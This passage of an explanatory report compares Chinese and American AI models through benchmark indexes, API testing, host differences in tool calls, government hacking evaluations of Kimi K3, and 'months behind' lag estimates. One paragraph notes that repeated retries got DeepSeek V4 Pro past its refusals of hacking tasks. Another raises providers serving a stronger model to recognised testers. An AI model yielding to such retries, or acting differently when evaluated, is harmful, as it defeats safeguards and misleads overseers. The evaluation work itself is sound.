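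A weakness in science and broad knowledge fits the scores better. Models acquire much of their knowledge in the first stage of training. K3.1 Pro shares that stage with K3, and Ryan Greenblatt had estimated that the stage was well behind the frontier. Contamination may still have helped Kimi elsewhere. Kimi came first on only one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, and it had stated that benchmark's hidden grading rules when outside researchers tested it.

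The gap also depends on whether a model counts before its weights are public. At the end of October, the best downloadable models were 26 points behind, while K3.1 Pro was 12 behind. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about a week later, which raised the open-weight score by 14 points without any new model.

### Why the gap widens when the test changes

Artificial Analysis had widened the gap once before. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 six points behind GPT-5.5 in late April. After the company introduced version 4.1 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Kimi K2.6 at 43 and GPT-5.5 at 55, a gap of 12 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from two points behind Kimi K2.6 in April to one point ahead of it.

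These revisions usually remove tests that no longer separate the best models. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the company had dropped three benchmarks that developers often cited in their marketing. The company removed an instruction-following test in June and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, in September, because the best models were scoring close to the maximum on both.

Saturation narrows the gap between two models' scores because the leader has little room left to improve while the follower can still gain points. For example, Artificial Analysis' full physics test has 70 questions, but the company left out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of the remaining 40, and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45%. If both models would also have solved all 30 easy questions, they would have scored 84% and 69% on the full test. The gap would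 have fallen from 27 points to about 15 with no change in either model's ability.

The percentage gap between Kimi and Astra would also shrink, from 38% on the hard questions to 18% on the full test. A headline gap of 3% or 18% therefore depends on how many easy questions the tester included, which the reader rarely knows. This is one reason many analysts prefer to express gaps in months.

Gaps on a fixed set of tests tend to shrink as the tests get old and widen when someone replaces them. This accounts for part of any narrowing reported between two revisions. A tester can also exaggerate the gap by keeping only the questions that trailing models get wrong. Artificial Analysis chose its hard physics questions based on what frontier models could already solve, not on nationality, but the effect on a trailing model is similar.

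Kimi K3's score depends on the version of the index. It had 57 points in July, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* later listed it at 44, almost certainly on one of the September or October versions. On version 5 it would have at most 32, because no model with published weights scored higher when that version launched. Comparing K3's July score with K3.1 Pro's 46 would make it look as if Moonshot's model had become much worse.

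Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, stores the scores from each version separately for this reason. In his snapshot of 2 November, 87 of the models had pages at Artificial Analysis but only 15 had a published total on version 5, so for a while it was hard to compare new models with old ones. Some revisions matter less. A change of graders in August moved most models by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The company also launched a Progress Index with version 5 to track ability over time on one continuous scale.

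The Intelligence Index could favour American models because AI models judge part of the work on AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the total, and all of the judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Using several judges prevents one company's model from determining the whole result, but it would not remove a bias that the judges share. K3's second place on this test in July suggests that any such bias is not large.

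Price also affects the comparison. Artificial Analysis compares the leading models at their highest effort settings, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost $10.04 per task. At its lowest setting it cost $0.98 and scored 35, which is below Kimi's 46. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at $26.54 per task. The 18-point gap in November therefore reflects what the best American model can do for a customer who hardly cares about cost.

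### What OpenRouter's rankings measure

OpenRouter ranks models by how many tokens they process, though many articles treat its rankings as a measure of capability. Developers often choose a model because it is cheap, which raises its ranking. In June, a task from the Intelligence Index cost $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.99 with GPT-5.5 and $1.78 with Claude Opus 4.8. V4 Pro scored 44 points, GPT-5.5 scored 55 and Opus 4.8 scored 56. Many companies would sensibly choose DeepSeek to sort a million customer emails.

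Usage on OpenRouter does not follow ability. In the last week of November, its users sent and received 252 trillion tokens, of which DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash handled 100 trillion. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, ranked only eighth by usage. Counting tokens also makes wordy models look more popular, because they write more for the same task. Kimi needed 150 million tokens to complete the tests on the old version of the index, compared with a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

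The nine-to-one ratio of Chinese to American usage covers only the ten most popular models. The rest of OpenRouter's models handled about 68 trillion tokens that week. If all of those models had been American, the Chinese lead would have been less than two to one.

Ranking models by spending gives a different result from ranking them by tokens. Writing code accounts for 16.2% of all spending on OpenRouter, and seven of the ten models that earn the most from it are non-Chinese. Of the ten models that process the most tokens across all tasks, seven are Chinese and three are American. Customers evidently spend more on American models when they write software, which suggests that they find these models better at it. But spending is also biased, because an expensive model can take a large share of the money even if few people use it.

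OpenRouter's figures also leave out cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines, as 刘 noted. Excluding cloud platforms probably leaves out a lot of American usage, while excluding private installations leaves out use of Chinese open-weight models, so it isn't clear which country the omissions favour.

Usage has changed far faster than ability. In the first week of December 2025, none of the nine leading models on OpenRouter's list was Chinese. A year later, Chinese models in the top ten handled about two thirds of OpenRouter's traffic, although American models were still well ahead on the Intelligence Index. Usage counts are more useful for assessing Michael Horowitz's argument that wide adoption may matter more than having the best model than for measuring the gap in ability.

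## How can a model be tested when its weights are not available?

A tester without the weights has to send questions to a model running on someone else's servers and record the answers. Outsiders test ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max this way. They also test some open-weight models this way in the first days after launch, when those models get the most attention. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. In October it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release the weights twelve days after launch, according to Franzen. Artificial Analysis scored both models before the public could download them.

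### Access, terms of use and filters

API tests are quick to start. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) describes trying K3 on launch day through the OpenRouter marketplace to avoid registering with Moonshot. A drawing of a pelican on a bicycle cost 25 cents. Running K3 independently would require the weights and about 20 of the H200 chips that CAISI uses, even at 8 bits per parameter.

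Closed models can be harder to access. Chinese cloud platforms generally ask customers to verify their identity, which is difficult for a foreigner without a Chinese phone number or company registration. ByteDance and Alibaba also sell models through international platforms, but those versions may differ from the ones sold in China. Terms of use usually forbid harmful activity, and automatic monitoring can flag a hacking test as an attack, so a tester without the developer's permission may lose the account halfway through.

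Chinese services have to screen for politically forbidden content, and many do so with a filter outside the model. Alibaba's cloud service, for example, can return an error about inappropriate content instead of an answer. Suppose a filter blocks 10 of 100 questions on modern Chinese history and the model answers 72 of the other 90 correctly. The model scores 72% if the tester counts blocked questions as wrong and 80% if the tester leaves them out. A careful tester would publish both figures.

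Refusals by the model itself are easier to get around. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but answered after a few repeat attempts. Retrying works because a model's choice of words is partly random, so it is less likely to work on a filter that applies the same rule every time.

### What the developer can change or see

The model behind an API can change during a test or soon after it. ByteDance upgraded Doubao 2.1 in September 2026 and kept the version number, so a score from July may not describe the model that customers were using in December. Some developers put a date in the model's name, as Moonshot did with kimi-k2-0905-preview, but testers still have to trust them not to change that version. Testers can run the same questions at the beginning and end of a test to see whether the results differ by more than chance.

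Changes in a model's Arena rating are hard to interpret from outside. In early August, Qwen3.8-Max entered the text ranking in fifth place with 1,496 points (王). By late November it had fallen to 26th with 1,484 points, while Kimi K3 had gained three points (王). New competitors explain much of the fall in rank. Qwen could have lost the 12 points because early voters happened to favour it, or because Alibaba had changed the model.

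Testers also can't see what precision a provider runs the model at, what hidden instructions it adds, or whether it shortens the model's reasoning when its servers are busy. The provider could serve a weaker version to save money, or a stronger one to an account it recognises as a tester's. A specially adapted version of Meta's Llama 4 did far better on Arena than the one people could download, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Testers can reduce this risk by buying access through an ordinary account and comparing the results with those from their official one.

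Private questions are at risk too, because the developer's servers receive them all. Artificial Analysis published K3's result on AA-Briefcase, its private test of office work, on launch day, so the tasks must have passed through servers that Moonshot ran or had approved. Moonshot would not have received the marking scheme, but a developer can have its own staff or a stronger model write good answers and then train the next version on them. There is no evidence that Moonshot did this. AISI avoids the problem with open-weight models by not using the developers' own services, but this isn't possible for Doubao or Qwen4-Max.

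### How far hosts of the same model can differ

Many companies may sell access to a model once its developer has published the weights. Their versions should be identical, but in 2025 Moonshot AI received complaints that its Kimi K2 model made mistakes with tools. Moonshot sent the same 4,000 requests to its own API and to other hosts, and its *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives the results from 15 November 2025.

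The test concerns tool calls, the messages in which a model asks for a web search, for example, or for a program to run. A call must follow an exact format or the tool won't work. Moonshot counted the share of calls that were valid, and also measured whether each host's copy called a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service:

match = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Because the model's answers are partly random, even Moonshot's own service matched itself only 84% of the time on average. Moonshot therefore accepted anything above 80%. These are some of the results for the September version of K2:

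| Host | Match with Moonshot's service | Tool calls made | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 100% |
| Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud) | 80% or more | 1,330 | 72.9% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Nebius's copy made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's. Together's made about the right number, but about 28% were faulty. If a task needed ten calls in a row without retries, an agent using Together's copy would finish only about 4% of the time (0.72 to the tenth power). Most scaffolds allow retries, so the real loss would be smaller, but each retry uses some of the token budget.

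Software faults can also cause differences like these, so they don't prove that the hosts had weakened the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models. The first attempt produced 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The main fault was that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so K2 often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also turned empty messages into stray code and discarded some good calls because their labels were in a slightly different format.

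After the repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls and matched Moonshot's service 83.6% of the time, about as often as repeated runs of that service matched each other. But 24% of vLLM's calls were still invalid, partly because the model called tools it had not been given. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM did not have.

This probably explains why six entries in Moonshot's full table, including vLLM, Volcano Engine and Together, have between 72% and 76% valid calls. Moonshot's 100% is for K2 with the Enforcer, while about 75% may be a fair figure for the weights with ordinary software. A tester should say which of the two setups was tested. The same goes for closed models, whose developers can add similar components without telling anyone.

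Moonshot has a commercial reason to make its competitors' hosting look bad. But it published the test software and half of the questions, so others can check its results. It also cited a test by Andon Labs that found Moonshot's official service better at tool calls (Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025)). OpenRouter, which sees how the hosts perform for real customers, found larger differences between them than standard benchmarks suggested (*Provider Variance*). Willison concluded that a host's level of quantisation isn't enough to predict how well its copy of the model will perform.

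Moonshot later found that wrong settings for how randomly the model chooses words caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores people reported for K2 Thinking, the next version. It began enforcing the right settings in its own service. When it released Kimi K2.6, it also published a broader set of six checks, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. One check uses competition mathematics with very long answers, because damage from quantisation may not show in short ones. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Evaluators could run it on a host before trusting any score from that host.

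### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They tested only hacking ability, and ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They did not explain further, but one likely concern is that a full evaluation would have exposed private tests to Moonshot.

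Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program, to reading and changing its memory, to running arbitrary code, which gives an attacker control of the target.

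*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. K3 earned all its points in the earlier stages and completed no full attacks on the 41 flaws tested, while the American models completed 20 on average. K3 may still be able to complete some attacks, since a model able to exploit 7% of such flaws would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty.

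K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain than its 44-point deficit to the American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI published a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. The three-point difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores could come from chance or a change in the test set-up, but it shows that small gaps on ExploitBench deserve little weight.

The two institutes then placed K3 on CAISI's overall scale of hacking ability. A model 400 points higher on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise an even chance to ten successes in eleven. The other models' positions came from many tasks covering several hacking skills, but K3's came from ExploitBench alone. K3's margin of error was therefore larger, and it could not account for K3 being better at other kinds of hacking. The scale may have understated K3, because GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on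 ExploitBench than on other hacking tasks. In CAISI's own tests, it was 17 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench but only nine behind on a set of hacking puzzles.

The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already finished the attack, the two best in six and seven attempts out of ten.

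That one success is better evidence than the failures. It shows that K3, once inside a small, poorly defended network, could sometimes attack it without help, and a hosting fault could not have produced that result. A failure might come from the model, the settings or the service. Still, the American models did so much better on both tests that a hosting fault is unlikely to explain the gap, especially since Moonshot had good reason to run its own new model properly.

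The results don't support a claim about K3's general ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but a model can be strong at programming and office work and still weak at hacking. As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the testers had switched off the American models' filters, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

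Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. AISI had planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were out, but neither institute seems to have published such a test. Their joint report, updated on 12 August, still called the results preliminary and based K3's overall score on ExploitBench alone.

K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer simulated networks. Because the tests are different, this doesn't show that the July result was wrong, but it does suggest that K3's first stage of training, which K3.1 Pro shares, could support much stronger hacking than the July version showed. Anyone with enough computing power and skill could have trained the published K3 weights further, so testing the model as released did not set an upper limit on what people could do with it.

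### Which closed Chinese models have independent results?

Alibaba's closed models have the widest test coverage. Artificial Analysis has ranked Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba offered only as a service. In late November, Qwen4-Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model for web development on Arena, in ninth place with 1,752 points. SuperCLUE has also tested Qwen4-Max.

Testing of ByteDance's Doubao depends more on Chinese groups, such as SuperCLUE and the laboratory at the University of Hong Kong's business school. Doubao was not among the Chinese models in the top 25 of Arena's text ranking in early August, although ByteDance's image generator Seedream 5.5 entered the image ranking in 11th place in November.

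Most of the detailed figures for Doubao come from ByteDance. At the launch of Seed 2.1 in June, the company reported that the model had the highest score on GDPval, a test of professional work, and was in the leading group on a newer benchmark, Agents' Last Exam (杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). ByteDance argued that the second test was too new for developers to have prepared for it. That is a fair reason to doubt that the model was tuned to the test, but the company could still have published only its best results.

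Baidu's Ernie has the least test evidence. Arena's users put a version of Ernie 5.0 in the top ten of the text ranking in January 2026. The contamination study by Qin and colleagues examined a Baidu model in much more detail, but that model was an open base model, not the one Baidu sells.

CAISI and AISI seem to have published no evaluation of Doubao, Ernie or Qwen4-Max. Chinese safety groups are better placed to evaluate these models because they can register with the mainland platforms. Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro using only an API, which shows that such work is possible without the weights.

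## How is a difference in scores turned into "months behind"?

When an official says that China is eight months behind, the figure comes from an analyst's comparison of thousands of right and wrong answers given by AI models. The analyst first puts all the models on one scale of ability, then finds when the leading country's models reached the follower's present level. Both steps involve choices that can change the estimate. In July 2026, one analyst put Moonshot's Kimi K3 anywhere from just over one month to about six months behind, depending on the method.

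### CAISI's scale of ability

CAISI uses item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. The AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. CAISI chose the simplest version of the theory, in which each model *i* has one ability, θi, and each task *j* has one difficulty, δj. The chance that the model solves the task is:

chance = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

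A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, adjusting them until the predicted chances best fit the recorded successes and failures. Because the program estimates difficulty too, the models don't all have to take the same tests. CAISI's graph of American and Chinese progress combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

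At this stage, CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five fields and to each benchmark within a field. Otherwise, a benchmark with 500 tasks would count far more than one with 40.

The scale uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 90% chance means odds of 9. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds:

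ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

This is the formula behind Arena's ratings, with a task in place of the rival model. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, 61% on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and 99% on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. The same gap in points therefore makes the most difference to success rates on tasks that the weaker model usually fails.

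A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 20% chance of success to 71%. The Decoder wrongly described it as a tenfold jump in probability, which is impossible for any model that already succeeds more than 10% of the time.

Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true difference probably lies between about 420 and 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds. These margins don't cover the larger simplification of using one number to represent all of a model's abilities. V4 Pro did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, even though Opus 4.6 has the higher overall score, 999. The score is an average across fields, so the results for a single field are more useful to a reader who cares only about that field.

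### From points to months

CAISI drew a straight trend line through the scores of each country's best models and found that the American line reached any given level roughly eight months before the Chinese one. It also compared V4 Pro with individual models and found that the closest was GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. If GPT-5 stands at about 800 points, the American frontier rose 460 points in that time, or about 54 points a month. The best American model's odds of solving a hard task therefore grew by a factor of about 1.4 each month.

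The conversion works well only if progress is steady, but progress was uneven. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and scored about 200 points higher. GPT-5.5 came out two and a half months later and scored another 261 points higher. A follower's lag in months therefore depends heavily on whether its score falls in a period of slow or fast progress.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the data needed to see this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, also with a form of IRT. As scaling01 explains, the index estimates two things about each benchmark, the ability a model needs to score 50% and how sharply scores rise with ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 on the scale and GPT-5 at 150. These American models each set a new record on the index:

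| American model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch found that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Earlier models improved by about six points a year.

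V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch's index, just below GPT-5, which puts it about eight and a half months behind, matching CAISI's estimate. The match is useful because sceptics had objected to CAISI's secret tests, and Epoch's index cannot include PortBench. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0. That is above GPT-5 Pro and below only the models from Gemini 3 Pro onwards, a lag of about five months. The two Chinese models' margins of error overlap, yet the 1.8-point gap between them changes the estimated lag by more than three months, because the top American score hardly rose between August and November 2025.

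### How Epoch defines the lag

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score to date and counted the time since an American model first beat it. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. At the end of 2025, for example, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight and a half months. The lag grows between Chinese releases and falls suddenly when a new Chinese model appears, so measuring only on release days will always give a smaller lag than measuring every day.

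The one-point tolerance can also change the result. If a tie with GPT-5 counts as catching up, V4 Pro's lag starts with the release of GPT-5 Pro and falls from eight and a half months to six and a half.

In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points between January and May 2026. These figures seem inconsistent, because eight points take about seven months on a trend of 14 points a year. Epoch compared the eight points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

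The definition explains most of the mismatch. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them, so a model that is probably weaker can count as equal. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

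Kimi K2.6 shows how counting close scores as ties can shorten the lag. On 28 May, it was the highest-scoring open-weight model, with 151.6 points in the version of the index that Epoch used. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, released just over six months earlier. But if K2.6 counted as tied with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which was 2.6 points ahead, the lag would be measured from the release of GPT-5.3 Codex in February and would be less than four months.

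Epoch's rule is useful for estimating how recently the frontier was at a level that the open-weight model might have reached. For the most likely lag in this period, six or seven months is a better estimate than four.

The same problem affects an older figure. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since 2023 at about three months, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the gap at seven points. That average includes American open-weight models. Until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model, so open-weight models had no lag while Chinese models still did. Since then, Chinese companies have made most of the leading open-weight models, and the open-weight and Chinese comparisons have become more alike.

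The index also changes when Epoch adds results and recalculates every model's score. In the October 2025 data, o3 was almost six points below GPT-5. By September 2026 it was three points below, though neither model had changed. A shift of three points equals about two and a half months on the current trend.

### Three ways to date Kimi K3

Labs release models one at a time, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. Counting from the American model scoring just above the follower gives a short lag, counting from the one just below gives a long lag, and fitting trend lines gives an estimate that depends less on individual releases.

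Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, 5.3 months after GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch's trend line passed 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch's margin of error for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, K3 would be weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro and about seven months behind, while at the top it would be stronger than GPT-5.4 Pro and less than three months behind. The American models' scores are uncertain too.

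scaling01 did the original calculation in July with a preliminary score of 155.5 and got the same range of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because the American models' scores were also slightly different then. Comparing fitted trend lines for the two countries gave 6.1 months.

### The estimates side by side

Other estimates come from surveys of the evidence. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind, according to the summary of a Chinese translation. The report covers military uses, hacking and biology as well as general benchmarks, which helps explain the wide range. Some of its evidence was old by the time the translation appeared in September. It compared Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, all of which came out by February. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that before K3 came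 out, American policymakers had relied on estimates of 6 to 12 months.

The main estimates differ in what they compare:

| Date | Source | Comparison | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, average since 2023 | ECI | 3 to 3.5 |
| About end of 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | ECI | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
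| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 and the best models | Its own assessment | 3 to 6 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro and public American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January | ECI | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | Nine benchmarks | 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
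| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and public American models | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 and public American models | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 by trend |
| July 2026 | thezvi | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | Judgement from many tests | At least 4, probably 6 |
| 2026 | CNAS | Chinese and American models | Several kinds of evidence | 3 to 12 |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4.5 |

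Apart from Artificial Analysis's result, most of the 2026 estimates overlap between four and eight months. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because two of the estimates use Epoch's index, and CAISI and AISI work together. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. That figure is a forecast, not a measurement like those in the table.

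### The effect of the tests and the dates

The two scaling01 results for Kimi K3 show how much the choice of tests matters. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. On Epoch's index, it was level with models released in February. scaling01 preferred Epoch's figure because agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index and its weights were chosen by hand. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old.

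A company that wants a model for office work and short programming tasks could reasonably conclude from Artificial Analysis's result that K3 was less than two months behind, but the same result would mislead a government that wants to know whether China can build models for research mathematics.

Even within one field, the lag depends on how models are matched. AISI compares each open-weight model with the closed models that perform most like it. On AISI's short hacking tasks, V4 Pro scored between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). That means a lag of five to eight and a half months. AISI's headline range of four to seven months leaves out the upper part of that estimate.

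All these estimates count from release dates, which may come long after a developer finishes training. If American companies hold a finished model for two months of safety testing and Chinese companies release theirs after one, the true difference in development is a month longer than the difference between release dates. scaling01 thought that more thorough American testing could add about a month. thezvi similarly argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 looked less far behind partly because DeepSeek released it as quickly as possible. The bias could run the other way if a Chinese company holds a model back, and outsiders rarely know when either side finished training.

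### Unreleased American models

Comparisons of public models also leave out models that American companies have not released to the public. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 without a general release. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February, although scaling01 could not confirm that they had exactly the same version. Epoch had no score for it, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures into an estimated score of 161 points, with a range from 158 to 166.

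If that estimate is right, publicly available models caught up on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. So Anthropic's staff had a model of that level about two months before the public did. This is one case, and other unreleased models may have been further ahead.

Adding Mythos Preview to the comparison hardly changes K3's lag, however, because the lag starts on the day the leaders passed K3's level, no matter how far their best model exceeds it. GPT-5.4 Pro, a public model, had passed that level on 5 March. Counting from the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview would add only nine days. The true correction is probably larger, since OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.4 Pro before releasing it.

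One weakness of the usual backward-looking lag is that it would not change on the day American labs doubled their lead in ability. scaling01 therefore also calculated a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Its trend line for Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score on 7 March 2027, 11 months after that model was announced, with a margin of error of about nine to 14 months. Using only Moonshot's faster trend gives late December 2026, or about eight and a half months.

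A forward-looking lag is more useful to defenders, who need to know how long they have before anyone can download a model with today's best abilities. But it is a forecast, and progress in one field has already been faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October, matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks about six and a half months after Anthropic announced the earlier Mythos Preview. The forecast concerned general ability, so this does not refute it, but anyone planning network defences around an 11-month lag would have had too little time.

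### Spending and the speed of the frontier

Most estimates of the lag in months ignore the cost of running the models. Epoch gives each model one score, so GPT-5.5 has 158.2 points in its data at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings. Moonshot ran K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, and thezvi noted that K3 cost more to run than Claude Fable 5 on one word-puzzle benchmark. At equal spending, K3 may be further behind the leading American models than its scores suggest.

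For cheaper models, the effect is the opposite. GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI used for its price comparison, scored 749 points to V4 Pro's 800 and was only five weeks older. In April, a customer with a small budget would have found little or no American lead, while one who could afford GPT-5.5 would have found the eight-month lead that CAISI reported.

A month of lag also represents more points than it used to. At the older rate of six ECI points a year, a seven-month lag equaled about three and a half points. At the present rate of 14 points a year, it equals about eight. China could therefore stay seven months behind while the difference in scores more than doubled.

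thezvi applied this to AISI's finding that the open-weight lag in hacking had shrunk since 2025. Because progress had become faster, he thought the difference in ability was roughly the same as before. AISI's figures do not test this directly, since they are in months, but they show why a shorter lag is not enough to prove that the follower is catching up. An analyst would also have to show that the gap in points, or in the odds of solving the same tasks, had become smaller.

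## What do a lab's technical reports reveal about its compute and costs?

A lag in months shows how far a lab trails today, but not whether it can keep up. That depends partly on compute, the amount of calculation the lab can use for training and experiments, and a technical report is often the best public evidence of it. An analyst checks the report for the model's size and design, the amount of training text, the chips and hours used, and the origin of the data, and notes which of these the developer left out.

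The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives unusually many of these figures for V3, DeepSeek's main model at the end of 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and this smaller number largely determines how much calculation each token needs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market as a version of its H100 chip with slower links between chips.

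### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method counts the calculations. Using a parameter once takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The model then has to work backwards through the same parameters to learn from its error, which takes about twice as much work. That makes six operations per active parameter for every token:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

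For V3, this is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The second method starts from the chips:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

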